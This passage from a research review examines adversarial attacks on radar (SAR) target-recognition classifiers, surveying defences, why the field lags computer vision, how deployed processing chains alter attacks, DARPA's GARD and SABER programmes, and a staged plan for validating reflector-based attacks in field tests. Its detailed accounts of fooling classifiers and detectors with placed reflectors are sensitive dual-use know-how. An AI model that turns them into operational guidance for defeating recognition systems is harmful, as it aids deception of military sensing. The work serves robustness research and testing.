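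*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces the noise with a generative model that produces several views of the object in the input, then combines the classifier's predictions for those views. On MSTAR, it had higher clean accuracy than randomised smoothing and was more robust to both ordinary gradient attacks and attacks designed for SAR. The guarantee above doesn't automatically apply to it, because the proof requires Gaussian noise. The generative model works from the attacked image, so an adaptive attacker could look for a scatterer that remains in all the synthesised views.

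Large pre-trained networks for remote sensing, often called foundation models, need separate tests. Many users may build classifiers on the same public network, which would give an attacker white-box access to most of each system. In Yu and colleagues' change-detection experiments, attacks transferred best between two networks with the same encoder. A useful test would build the attack using only the public network, then try it on several classifiers derived from that network.

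### Testing practice

| Defence | Attacks in the test | Did the attacker know the defence? | Unseen kind of attack? | Public code or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Peng and colleagues) | PGD, SMGAA | Apparently yes | Yes, scatterers, with little benefit | Unclear |
| Scatterer training (Peng and colleagues) | SMGAA, PGD | Apparently yes | Yes, PGD, with lower accuracy than no defence | Unclear |
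| Bayesian detector (Ye and colleagues) | OTSA | No attack on the uncertainty score | No | No link in the paper |
| SGCIF-VAE | Weak and stronger perturbations | Unclear | Unclear | Code promised on acceptance |
| Cascade for range profiles (Shen and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, transfer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Semantic smoothing | Gradient and SAR-specific attacks | Unclear | Yes, since it does not train on attacks | Unclear |
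| Architecture search (*BLTOO-MFFL*) | Several types | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Public code and weights matter because outsiders find many of the faults in defences. The code for every defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke was public or available on request.

### What radar physics offers a defender

A radar records more than the greyscale image that most classifiers receive, so a defender could check whether the parts of the record agree. The simplest check uses phase. If the defender keeps the complex image, recalculates the brightness of each pixel and compares the result with the greyscale copy, any later edit to that copy shows up immediately. A reflector on the ground would pass this check because its echo has a genuine phase.

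Another check is to split the synthetic aperture into shorter looks. MSTAR's aperture covers about 3°, so three looks would cover 1° each, with a third of the resolution along the flight path. A 1 m edge that faces the radar in one look would nearly vanish in the next, while a corner reflector would stay bright in all three. But vehicles have both edges and corners, so neither pattern proves that anyone has altered the scene.

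Looks from very different directions should be more useful. SAIPAS's four reflectors caused errors at an overall rate of 69.1%. If errors from two directions were independent at that rate, both labels would be wrong about 48% of the time, and the two wrong labels would not always match. On unaltered vehicles, a network with 98% accuracy would give conflicting labels about 4% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, and an attacker could optimise the reflectors' layout to produce the same wrong label from every side.

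Polarisation can distinguish some kinds of reflector. The horizontally and vertically polarised echoes have opposite signs after a wave bounces off two plates, but the same sign after one or three bounces. Subtracting one channel from the other therefore removes the echo from a three-plate corner reflector and keeps the echo from a two-plate one. An unusual number of three-bounce points around a vehicle might justify a closer look. Researchers can't test this on the usual MSTAR images, which have only one polarisation.

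A defender could catch many of the scatterers that SMGAA adds by flagging bright points in a vehicle's radar shadow. An attacker might adapt by switching to OTSA, which this check would miss because it puts its scatterers on the vehicle itself.

These checks are likely to work better against digital attacks than against real objects, which obey the physics being checked. None of the defences in the table is described as comparing separately recorded looks or polarisations. An adaptive test would have to give the attacker the consistency score, so that the attacker could search for changes that alter the label while keeping the score low. SMGAA and OTSA could not provide that test in their current form because they add brightness values, which gives the defender no combined phase to check.

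## Why does robustness research here lag behind computer vision?

Robustness research started years earlier in computer vision. Researchers there described adversarial examples in 2013, whereas Gao and colleagues credit a 2021 paper with the first analysis of them on radar datasets. The first systematic review of AI security in remote sensing seems to be *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). Research on backdoor attacks also started later in radar. In these attacks, someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen pattern later triggers a wrong answer. Researchers had already shown them on face recognition and traffic signs when Gao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no public work on such attacks against radar recognition.

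The field is also much smaller. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests how well language models can break published defences, selected 211 varied defences with public code from just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues list nine defences for radar recognition, whether or not their code is available.

The field's late start and small size explain some of the lag, but not why nobody seems to have published a measured attack on SAR recognition.

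### Secrecy

A vision researcher can buy a car with a camera system, or send images to a commercial service and study its output, but military recognition software is not for sale in this way. Labelled SAR images are also scarce, which Lemeire and colleagues attribute to confidentiality and cost. Military funding doesn't necessarily solve the data problem. The US Air Force's basic-research office supported SAIPAS, but the team still worked with the public MSTAR images.

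Gao and colleagues point out that in a real contest neither side knows the other's system, and the attacker gets no feedback on whether an alteration worked. Yet most of the attacks they review assume white-box access. Some tests do limit what the attacker knows. Gao and colleagues describe one black-box attack that fooled SAR classifiers on over 60% of images without using any of the classifiers' training images. The synthetic-to-measured tests in *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* also hide the target network's outputs from the attacker. But the target networks in such tests are still public designs trained on public images, and an operational network may differ from them in ways that outsiders can't check.

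A team could make the first measurement without any classified data or software. It could train AConvNet on public images, put reflectors beside a vehicle, record the scene with a radar and test how the network classifies the resulting image. Secrecy therefore does not explain why this measurement is missing. It becomes an obstacle only when the team wants to know whether the result holds for a network in service.

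### Cost

Gao and colleagues say that radar images cost more to acquire than optical ones, but neither they nor Lemeire and colleagues give prices. Du and colleagues needed little more than a printer, a tall building and a drone for their trial of printed patches. A radar version of the trial would need an aircraft with an imaging radar, a crew, a site and permission to fly.

An aircraft flying at 50 m/s, 5 km from the vehicle, with the beam arriving 15° above the horizontal, as in SAIPAS's simulation, could circle the vehicle in about ten minutes. Three circles would be enough to test the vehicle bare, with randomly placed reflectors, and with an optimised layout. Most of the money would probably go on getting the aircraft and radar to the site, so further tests on the same day should be fairly cheap.

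A satellite gets roughly one view of a vehicle per pass, so covering many directions takes many passes, or several vehicles parked at different headings. Europe's Sentinel-1 images are free, but their standard resolution is about 5 by 20 m, so a tank would fill only one or two pixels. They are therefore more useful for attacks on ship recognition than on vehicle recognition.

Car radar offers a check on the cost explanation. Research on it needs much the same knowledge of waves and neural networks, but the sensor is cheap and a car park can serve as the test site. By 2023, *MetaWave* and *TileMask* had reported measured attacks on these short-range sensors, as one would expect if access to a sensor were the main obstacle. However, a laboratory can form SAR images of small objects by sliding a radar along a rail, which costs far less than flying, and no attack on a recognition network seems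 to have come from that either.

### No common budget

Computer vision's leaderboards work because everyone attacks the same images within the same pixel limit. Radar papers limit different things, including pixel values, the warping of a grid, scatterers, reflectors and surface materials. Even pixel limits can rank attacks in opposite orders, depending on whether they count the changed pixels or measure the largest change in grey level. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces tests of several attacks on a network that classifies ships in SAR images. PGD cut the network's accuracy to 29% by changing 93% of the pixels by up to 16 grey levels. Another attack changed a single pixel by the full 255 levels and left accuracy at about 80%.

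Attacks on the scene itself are even harder to rank. SAIPAS achieved a fooling rate of 69.1% with four reflectors, and SAR-AE-SFP, the surface-fading attack of Cui and colleagues, achieved 64%. Deciding which attack is better would require a common measure of how much each changes the scene.

One way to compare the size of the two attacks is by the change in radar cross-section. A single reflector of the size used in SAIPAS adds up to about 313 m² when it faces the radar. The fading attack in SAR-AE-SFP can remove no more than the vehicle's own return, which is around 200 m² if the vehicle reflects like a pickup truck, so it makes the smaller change by this measure. Another way is to compare the area of material involved. SAIPAS then makes the smaller change, because its four reflectors use about 1.1 m² of metal plate, while the fading attack can alter the vehicle's whole outer surface, which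 is tens of square metres. Both measures are reasonable, but they rank the attacks in opposite orders. The attacks also used different networks and images, with measured vehicles in one case and simulated vehicles in the other.

*ARMOR* avoids the problem by borrowing vision's pixel budgets, but the resulting scores reveal little about how a network would cope with reflectors.

This obstacle would be the easiest to remove. Organisers could fix the number and strength of the added objects, specify where they can be placed, supply one simulator, and keep some viewing directions hidden for the final score. They could rank altered surfaces separately. None of this requires radar time, although the rankings would be only as reliable as the simulator.

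### Expertise

Credible work needs expertise in electromagnetics, signal processing and machine learning, and some of the faults described earlier seem to come from a lack of expertise in one of them. For example, Cui and colleagues blamed speckle for errors on images from a simulator that doesn't produce speckle. Ye and colleagues tested their uncertainty detector only against an attack that wasn't designed to account for uncertainty, and a specialist in adversarial defences would probably have questioned that choice.

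Other faults are more likely shortcuts. Peng and colleagues add brightness values instead of echoes, but their paper shows that they know how a radar forms an image. Collaboration can also supply missing expertise. A school of electrical and mechanical engineering developed SAIPAS with a machine-learning institute, and its radar model is among the more detailed. The car-radar attacks show that teams can combine these skills when they have a sensor to work with. A shortage of expertise probably slows the field and leaves errors uncaught, but it does not explain the missing measurements well.

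### What gets published

An attack needs to succeed only once, under conditions its designers choose, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against everything. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this makes attacks easier to publish. The table compares counts of attacks and defences from several reviews. The last three rows are Zhang's counts of papers that other reviews cite.

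| Literature | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar recognition (Gao and colleagues) | 18 | 9 | 2.0 |
| General image recognition (Sun and colleagues) | 32 | 60 | 0.5 |
| AI security and privacy, 16 reviews | 644 | 518 | 1.2 |
| Physical attacks on surveillance systems, one survey | 25 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Visual attacks in the physical world, one survey | 56 | 31 | 1.8 |

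These ratios depend heavily on which reviews are included. Among the 16, a review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attack papers for each defence paper. This ratio falls to 1.1 if only the black-box review is left out, or rises to 1.9 if only the certified robustness review is.

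Radar's two-to-one ratio in favour of attacks is therefore not unusual. It lies between the ratios in the two surveys of physical attacks in vision, and the vision conferences in Youqian Zhang's sample favour attacks much more strongly, by 4.6 to one at CVPR, 10 to one at ICCV and 17 to one at ECCV. A preference for attacks can't explain why radar lags behind vision if vision research shares it.

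The difficulty of publishing negative results may still affect which radar experiments people choose to do. A simulated attack takes computing time and usually works, because its designers also choose the test conditions. A flight test costs far more, and a team that found its optimised reflectors no better than random ones might struggle to publish the result. Computer vision has enough researchers that some will check old claims anyway, but radar may not. Even for aerial photographs, an apparent second set of adversarial patch measurements turned out to repeat the numbers of the first.

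### Is the lag overstated?

Computer vision's lead is clearest on benchmarks such as RobustBench, where a network's rank does not show how well it would withstand a physical attack such as a printed patch. Coverage within vision is also uneven. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) notes that earlier surveys paid less attention to object detection than to image classification, although driverless cars depend on detection.

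Radar researchers have accounted for some of the attacker's practical limits. Ye and colleagues keep every scatterer on the vehicle, SAIPAS assumes that the radar may come from any side, and the synthetic-to-measured attacks do not use the target network. These conditions are stricter than those of a white-box attack within a pixel limit, but not all of them are new. Sun and colleagues list EOT, a 2018 vision method that already optimised an attack over many changes of viewpoint. When EOT was applied to a 3D-printed turtle, a classifier labelled the turtle a rifle from most angles. Radar's attacker models therefore compare well with those used in vision's leaderboards, but not with those in vision's best physical experiments.

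The lag can also be observed only in public research. Youqian Zhang suggests that companies may use defences they never describe in papers. The same could be true of armed forces and their contractors, in which case radar systems would be better tested than the literature suggests. Unpublished work could equally include trials in which the systems failed.

Optical remote sensing is in a better position than radar because its images are similar enough to ordinary photographs for the same tools to work. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) tests one training method on both PASCAL VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and DIOR, which contains aerial and satellite images. A radar team would first have to decide what a grey level means. Even so, Mei, Lian and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Deep Learning-Based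 Image Classification*, were surprised by the lack of comprehensive robustness studies in remote sensing and built a benchmark to help fill the gap. Tools borrowed from computer vision also don't solve the problem of printing a patch large enough for a satellite to see.

### What money and data would change

Radar images are becoming easier to get. By June 2025, ICEYE was operating 48 SAR satellites and Capella Space 7, according to Lemeire and colleagues. More satellites mean shorter waits and a wider choice of viewing directions. Capella and Umbra also publish free sample images with a resolution finer than a metre. Archived images can supply backgrounds and ordinary vehicles for training, but someone still has to put an altered vehicle on the ground before the satellite passes.

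Training data are also improving. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, argues that features such as single-object scenes make MSTAR artificially easy. In preliminary tests on the newer ATRNet-STAR dataset, shifting or rotating the target reduced performance substantially. Attack papers have started to use this dataset too, including *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints* (2025). They will need to report how often a simple shift causes an error, because otherwise a fooling rate on ATRNet-STAR could consist largely of mistakes the network would make without any attack. Networks such as SARATR-X, which are pre-trained on large collections of SAR images, should reduce the number of labelled images each new classifier needs.

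With enough funding, a university team could run the missing flight experiment on its own network, repeat it on other vehicles and publish the images for others to check. But it still would not know an operational system's training images, its processing steps or the confidence at which it raises an alarm. Even if the team measured precisely how often four reflectors fool its own copy of AConvNet, it would have to guess how often they would fool the operational system. Only someone with access to that system could measure this, and the owner would have to agree to publish the result.

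## How does a deployed system differ from a benchmark classifier?

A benchmark classifier receives a finished image with one vehicle near the middle and chooses among, say, ten classes. In an operational system, somebody first decides where to look, a radar records the scene, software finds the vehicle in it, and usually a person reads the result. An attack must still work after all of these steps, although some could strengthen it. Few measurements exist of how each step affects an attack, so much of the account below is inferred from how radars and image software work.

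### One observation, from request to report

Suppose an analyst wants to know what is parked at a depot where somebody has put reflectors around a tank. The first step is tasking, which means choosing the sensor, time, resolution and direction. At a resolution of 3 m, the tank would fill only about three pixels, too few for the layout of the reflectors to matter much. But tasking can also help the attacker, because satellites follow predictable orbits and people on the ground can work out the few directions from which a given satellite will image the depot. In the SAIPAS simulations, one reflector placed with rough knowledge of the direction fooled the network more often than three placed without it.

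An aircraft carrying the sensor never flies a perfectly straight path. Navigation instruments record most of the deviations, and the processor corrects for them. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an unrecorded deviation of 7.5 mm towards the target shifts the phase of its echo by half a cycle. Errors that vary along the path smear each point into its neighbours, which should weaken attacks that depend on exact pixel values. *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) lists phase errors among the robustness tests for SAR classifiers. Many processors remove the remaining errors with autofocus, which estimates them from the image, often using isolated bright points. A corner reflector is such a point, so it could help the processor sharpen the whole image, including the tank. A reflector that swayed in the wind might blur the image instead.

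Calibration then converts pixel values into a physical measure of brightness. Researchers working with MSTAR often divide each image by its brightest pixel instead, so one bright reflector can make the rest of the tank appear dimmer. A system with a fixed, calibrated scale would not have this weakness.

Many systems also filter out speckle and resample the image to a different pixel size. Peng and colleagues applied similar processing to MSTAR images after attacking them. The table gives fooling rates, in per cent, averaged over eight networks. The C&W and DeepFool attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, while SVA spreads each change over neighbouring pixels.

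| Attack | No processing | Added noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.8 | 19.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 12.7 |
| DeepFool | 96.1 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| SMGAA, three scatterers | 87.2 | 86.8 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| SVA | 85.6 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 83.1 |

The two attacks that did best on unprocessed images did worst after every kind of processing. Noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 grey levels stopped most of them. The resizing result for SMGAA means little, because the attack already works at the smaller image size. An attacker who knew about a filter could also include it in the optimisation, but these tests did not cover that case.

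### Finding the tank and cutting it out

A detector has to search a scene that may cover many square kilometres. A common radar method flags a pixel if its power is high enough relative to the average power of its surroundings. In an invented example, the surroundings are 100 pixels with a power of 1 each and the threshold is ten times their average, so the detector flags a pixel on a tank with a power of 50. If one of the surrounding pixels contains a reflector with a power of 1,000, the average rises to about 11 and the threshold to about 110, so the detector misses the tank pixel, though it would still flag the reflector. A detector that used the median would hardly be affected, and a reflector elsewhere in the scene could draw attention to the tank instead of hiding it.

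The software then cuts out a small image around each detection. If it centres the cut-out on a reflector, the tank ends up off to one side and other reflectors may fall outside the frame. Peng and colleagues trained their networks on cut-outs shifted by up to 20 pixels, or about 4 m, but computed and scored their attacks on centred ones. A poorly centred cut-out might therefore make the attack fail, or cause an error unrelated to the attack.

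An operational classifier may also return "unknown" when its confidence is low. This would probably stop only a minority of these attacks, because when three scatterers fooled an undefended AConvNet, its average confidence in the wrong class was 91.0%.

The remaining steps compare the label with other information. A tracker follows the object over time, and reflectors on the ground stay behind when the tank drives away. A camera may show a tank where the radar software reports a truck. A person may notice four unexplained bright points, or may accept the label because there are hundreds of cut-outs to review.

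### Why the probabilities must be conditional

The following numbers are hypothetical. The system still detects and crops an attacked tank with probability 0.7. If it does, the classifier gives the wrong class with probability 0.5. If that happens, the error escapes fusion and human review with probability 0.4. Writing D for detection, M for misclassification and E for escape:

P(D and M and E) = P(D) · P(M | D) · P(E | D and M) = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

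The system finds 70 of 100 attacked tanks, mislabels 35 of those, and passes 14 of the wrong labels to the user. The system-level error rate is 14%, although the classifier's fooling rate is 50% (assuming it would have labelled all 70 correctly without the attack).

The vertical bar means "given that", and it matters because the steps are not independent. A benchmark measures the fooling rate on every tank, including those a detector would have missed. Suppose the classifier would be fooled on 50 tanks if it were shown all 100. The system could then find and mislabel anywhere from 20 to 50 tanks, depending on how much the detected tanks overlap with those 50. With the same escape probability, between 8 and 20 wrong labels would reach the user. Bright reflectors may well make a tank easier to detect and easier to mislabel, which would push the result towards the upper end.

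The last probability has the same problem, because analysts who catch 60% of a classifier's ordinary mistakes may catch a larger share of those caused by an attack that leaves visible bright points, or a smaller share if the attack produces a convincing truck.

### Vehicles that never reach the classifier

In the example, the system fails to report 30 of the 100 tanks. If it would find 95 without the attack, the attack hides 25. That is fewer than the 35 the classifier mislabels, but more than the 14 whose wrong labels reach the user. A classifier test cannot measure these failures because every test image is a crop that already contains a vehicle. The person reviewing the detections also won't see a missed tank without searching the whole scene.

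An attack can make an object detector miss many more objects with little change in how often it mislabels the ones it finds. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, from a US-funded test platform, include a test on computer-generated street scenes. An attack on the colour and depth data raised the share of objects that an undefended detector missed from 3% to 21%, while the share it mislabelled rose only from 3% to 4%. Among the objects it still found, labelling errors therefore rose from about 3% to 5%, which would look like a failed attack in a classifier test. The detector also reported about 23 non-existent objects per image, up from one. The percentages are rough because the test used only 20 images.

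### What GARD built

Armory came out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *GARD* gives two reasons for the programme: existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to find defences against broad classes of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

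GARD's public output consists mainly of tools. Armory runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and researchers can alter its scenarios to check that a defence still works (DARPA, 2021). Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that began outside GARD. The programme also released APRICOT, over 1,000 photographs containing printed adversarial patches, and a set of example defences from Google for researchers to practise on. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office.

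Armory's *Scenarios* includes a scenario that uses SAR. A network receives radar and multispectral images of the same place from the So2Sat dataset and sorts them into 17 local climate zones, categories based on buildings and land cover. The radar input keeps the real and imaginary parts of the echo, so it includes phase. Separate parts of the network process each sensor's data, and the final layer combines their outputs. The attacker may change only one sensor's data, and only within a patch.

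In Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*, a network combining radar and optical images classified 58.3% of 1,000 clean examples correctly. A patch covering 5% of the radar image cut this to zero, as did a patch on the optical image. JPEG compression, the baseline defence, lowered clean accuracy to 55.6% and did not help against the attack. Adding a second sensor therefore does not automatically protect a classifier. When a network learns to combine two inputs, an extreme signal from one can outweigh a normal signal from the other. Classifying each sensor's data separately and flagging disagreements might have exposed the attack.

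This attack was digital and assumed a very capable attacker. So2Sat images are 320 m across, so a patch filling 5% of one covers about half a hectare of ground. Controlling the amplitude and phase of radar echoes over that area would be far harder than placing a few reflectors. All the larger patches also reduced accuracy to zero, so the test cannot show which sensor was more vulnerable.

Another scenario uses xView, a set of satellite photographs with 62 kinds of object. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) gives a mean average precision of 0.284 on 100 clean images. The strongest attack used a 75-by-75-pixel patch and lowered the score to 0.071. JPEG compression raised the score slightly under two of the six attack settings and lowered it under the other four. At xView's resolution of about 30 cm, even the smallest patch, 50 pixels wide, would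 be 15 m across on the ground. The platform also has a scenario based on the RESISC-45 aerial photographs, and a pedestrian-tracking scenario in which the patch must keep the same pattern throughout a video.

GARD gave researchers a common way to test defences, including defences against attacks on combined sensors. Apart from the APRICOT photographs, though, these scenarios add the attack in software, and none uses a radar to measure a physically altered object.

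### SABER and the move to field tests

In March 2025, DARPA launched a successor effort with a different aim. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations were done in laboratory conditions, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

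*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes planned exercises in which a red team may attack a system at eight points, from its surroundings and sensors to its training data and the running model. The first exercise involves a self-driving ground vehicle, and the second a drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each lasts nine months, with field experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed or make the drone's mission fail, and a misclassified image that does neither would not count as a success.

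DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds conditions that benchmark tests usually leave out. The red team must consider several sensors at once, and its score depends partly on how far it degrades the decisions of a person supervising the system. The experiments vary the attackers' knowledge, from white-box access to almost none, and how conspicuous the attack is. Improving the defences is outside the programme, but the red team will share its findings with the system's operators.

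The main score combines performance P, time T and cost C:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is performance under attack divided by performance without it. T and C are the time and money needed to create the attack, on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. With equal weights and P = T = C = 0.6, R is about 1.67. Halving T and C raises R to 2.5, an improvement of 50%, even though the vehicle drives no slower. The last experiment in each exercise aims for a 40% improvement, so reaching that target would not by itself show that the attacks had become more effective. For the drone, the slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator of P, which would lower R as the attack improved. Presumably DARPA means the success rate under attack.

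Work has begun only recently. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. The field exercises require a Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. The plans do not include recognition in SAR images. The ground vehicle's sensors include a radar, but its task is to cross terrain.

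### Official guidance and what remains unpublished

The US Department of Defense now has test guidance specific to AI. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since December 2024, sets policy and procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For earlier tests, during development, the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for attention to how people and machines work together, including whether users trust a system too much or too little. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods, alongside continuous testing and checks while the system is running. The department now also uses the name Department of War, under which it issued *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). That document, in force since February 2026, covers cyber testing during development.

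These documents give programme managers and testers guidance on how to work and do not report test results. The Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

Official sources confirm that such recognition systems are in use. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find and classify objects in drone video, and Bastian shows drones that identify targets in live video and gun turrets with automatic aiming. Performance figures are much harder to find. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose analysts identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures come from press reporting and do not separate SAR from other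 sensors, but they are far below the 99% that networks reach on MSTAR.

There seem to be no official public figures for how often deployed SAR recognition systems miss vehicles, how many false alarms they raise per square kilometre, or how often analysts overrule them. An outsider therefore cannot replace the 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in the example with measured values for any deployed system.

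## What would it take to validate an attack on an operational system?

The owner of a recognition system, or an evaluator working with the owner's permission, can measure the probabilities that outsiders have to guess. Starting with simple objects and adding one difficulty at a time makes more sense than parking an altered vehicle where the operational sensor will see it and waiting for the analyst's report. If the analyst still identified the vehicle correctly, the evaluator would not know whether the reflectors were too dim, the layout was slightly off or the analyst had corrected the system's label.

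The table sets out a five-stage programme. Nobody seems to have published results from such a programme for SAR recognition, but calibration teams and military testers already use most of its parts.

| Stage | Test | What a success supports | Result that should stop the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated against measured echoes of calibration objects | The simulator is right about isolated objects | Errors exceed a tolerance set in advance |
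| 2 | Altered target in a chamber or on a turntable | The alteration changes the echo as predicted, and the change affects a classifier | The change is no larger than the difference between repeat measurements, or the classifier ignores it |
| 3 | Flights with a research radar | The attack fools a known classifier in flight | Optimised objects do no better than random ones |
| 4 | Satellite passes over an instrumented site | The attack works with another sensor and on other days | Calibration reflectors look normal but the attack has no effect |
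| 5 | Blinded trial on the real processing chain | The attack causes wrong or missing reports in this system | Users get no more of these than they do for unaltered vehicles |

### Objects whose echoes are known

The evaluators first measure metal spheres, flat plates and corner reflectors, whose echoes can be calculated from theory, and compare the measurements with the simulator's output. The acceptable error depends on the attack. An extra 1.5 dB of brightness made SMGAA far more successful, so a simulator with that much error could not predict how well the attack would work. A tolerance of about 0.5 dB would be safer and looks achievable. When researchers checked the Sentinel-1B satellite against 1.5 m reflectors in Queensland, the average difference from theory was 0.53 dB.

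The reflectors have to be accurate too. Peak cross-section grows with the fourth power of the plates' length, so a 1% error in length changes it by 4%, or 0.17 dB. The ground around the reflector can cause a larger error. If the background returns a hundredth of the reflector's power (a signal-to-clutter ratio of 20 dB), its amplitude is a tenth of the reflector's, and it can raise or lower the measured brightness by up to 0.9 dB, depending on phase. At a ratio of 30 dB, the error stays below 0.3 dB. Garthwaite, Lawrie and colleagues (2015), in *Corner Reflectors as the Tie Between InSAR and GNSS Measurements*, found average ratios of about 30 to 50 dB for the Queensland reflectors in images from four satellites.

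Changing the size of a reflector is another check. Balz and colleagues report that doubling a corner reflector's size in RaySAR doubles the amplitude of its echo. That is correct if size means the area of the plates, but doubling their length should quadruple the amplitude.

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) directs testers to set acceptance criteria at the start and forbids them to validate a simulation with data used to build or fit it. If engineers adjust the simulated reflectors to match one set of measurements, they need a new set to show that the adjustment worked. A 2016 Pentagon memo, DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation Used in Operational Test*, calls it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate to conditions that differ significantly from those of the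 validation. A simulator validated with reflectors on open grass would therefore still need to be validated with reflectors beside armour.

### The altered target on a turntable

An anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs radio waves, removes most unwanted echoes, and a turntable lets evaluators measure the target from every azimuth. Turning the target through 3° in front of a fixed radar gives much the same data as flying a radar past it along a 3° aperture. At a wavelength of 3.12 cm, this resolves detail of about 30 cm, as in MSTAR, so evaluators can give the resulting image to a classifier.

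Large objects are difficult to test because, by the usual rule, the waves reaching an object of width D are nearly flat only beyond a distance of 2D²/λ, which is about 3.1 km for a 7 m vehicle. Some facilities use a large curved mirror to flatten the waves, and others correct for the curvature in processing. Evaluators can also measure a one-tenth-scale model at ten times the frequency. This works well for bare metal but less reliably for absorbing materials, whose properties change with frequency.

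The most useful measurement at this stage is of an effect that SAIPAS leaves out. The evaluators record the bare target, the reflectors alone and the two together, keeping the phase each time, and calculate

E_interaction = E_both − E_target − E_reflectors

If the echoes simply added up, the result would be zero. Any remainder comes from waves bouncing between the reflectors and the target, one blocking the other, or measurement error. The target must stay still, because a shift of 0.4 mm along the line of sight changes the phase by about 10° and leaves a false remainder of about 17% of the target's amplitude.

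Repeat measurements show how much of the remainder is error. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026), which uses a programmable reflecting surface to imitate recorded radio signals, divides the squared difference between the imitation and the original by the original's energy. It applies the same measure to repeated recordings of an unchanged scene to get a noise floor. A radar team could get its own noise floor from two recordings of the bare vehicle. If adding the reflectors changes the image by no more than this floor, they have no measurable effect that an attack could use.

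Few attack papers describe their failures, but *Tailor-Made Metasurface Camouflage* (2025) reports failed trials as well as the successful one. The experiment measured an altered target in an anechoic chamber, using a disc with a known echo for calibration. The paper describes positioning the surface relative to the target as a significant challenge. The experiment measured only the strength of the echo and did not involve a classifier, so it is a precedent for the measurement but not for an adversarial attack.

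### Flights and their controls

A flight test adds motion errors, real ground and the full image processing. A wrong label then has more possible causes besides the attack, and each control rules out one of them.

| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Unaltered vehicle, before and after the other conditions | How often the classifier errs anyway, and whether the radar or the ground changed during the day |
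| The same number of objects, equally strong, placed at random | Whether the optimised placement matters |
| A conventional decoy | Whether the attack beats ordinary deception |
| The optimised objects, removed and put back several times | How much position error the attack tolerates |

The unaltered vehicle needs more than one pass. If the classifier labels it correctly on the first pass but gets 8% of the repeat passes wrong, the test would show a fooling rate of 8% even with no attack.

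Random placement removed most of the effect in the SAIPAS simulations. The evaluators should test several random layouts, since any one might be unusually good or bad. For the decoy, they could ask a camouflage specialist to place the same number of reflectors without a network. Flying the conditions in random order keeps changes in wind or soil moisture from favouring one of them. If the ground crew receives only numbered plans, it can't take more care over the optimised layout.

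The crew should place the reflectors more than once, because Lemeire and colleagues assume that each one stands exactly at the position found by the search. They also warn that the layout stops being optimal if the vehicle moves. The crew should measure the reflectors' actual positions each time and deliberately shift them on some flights.

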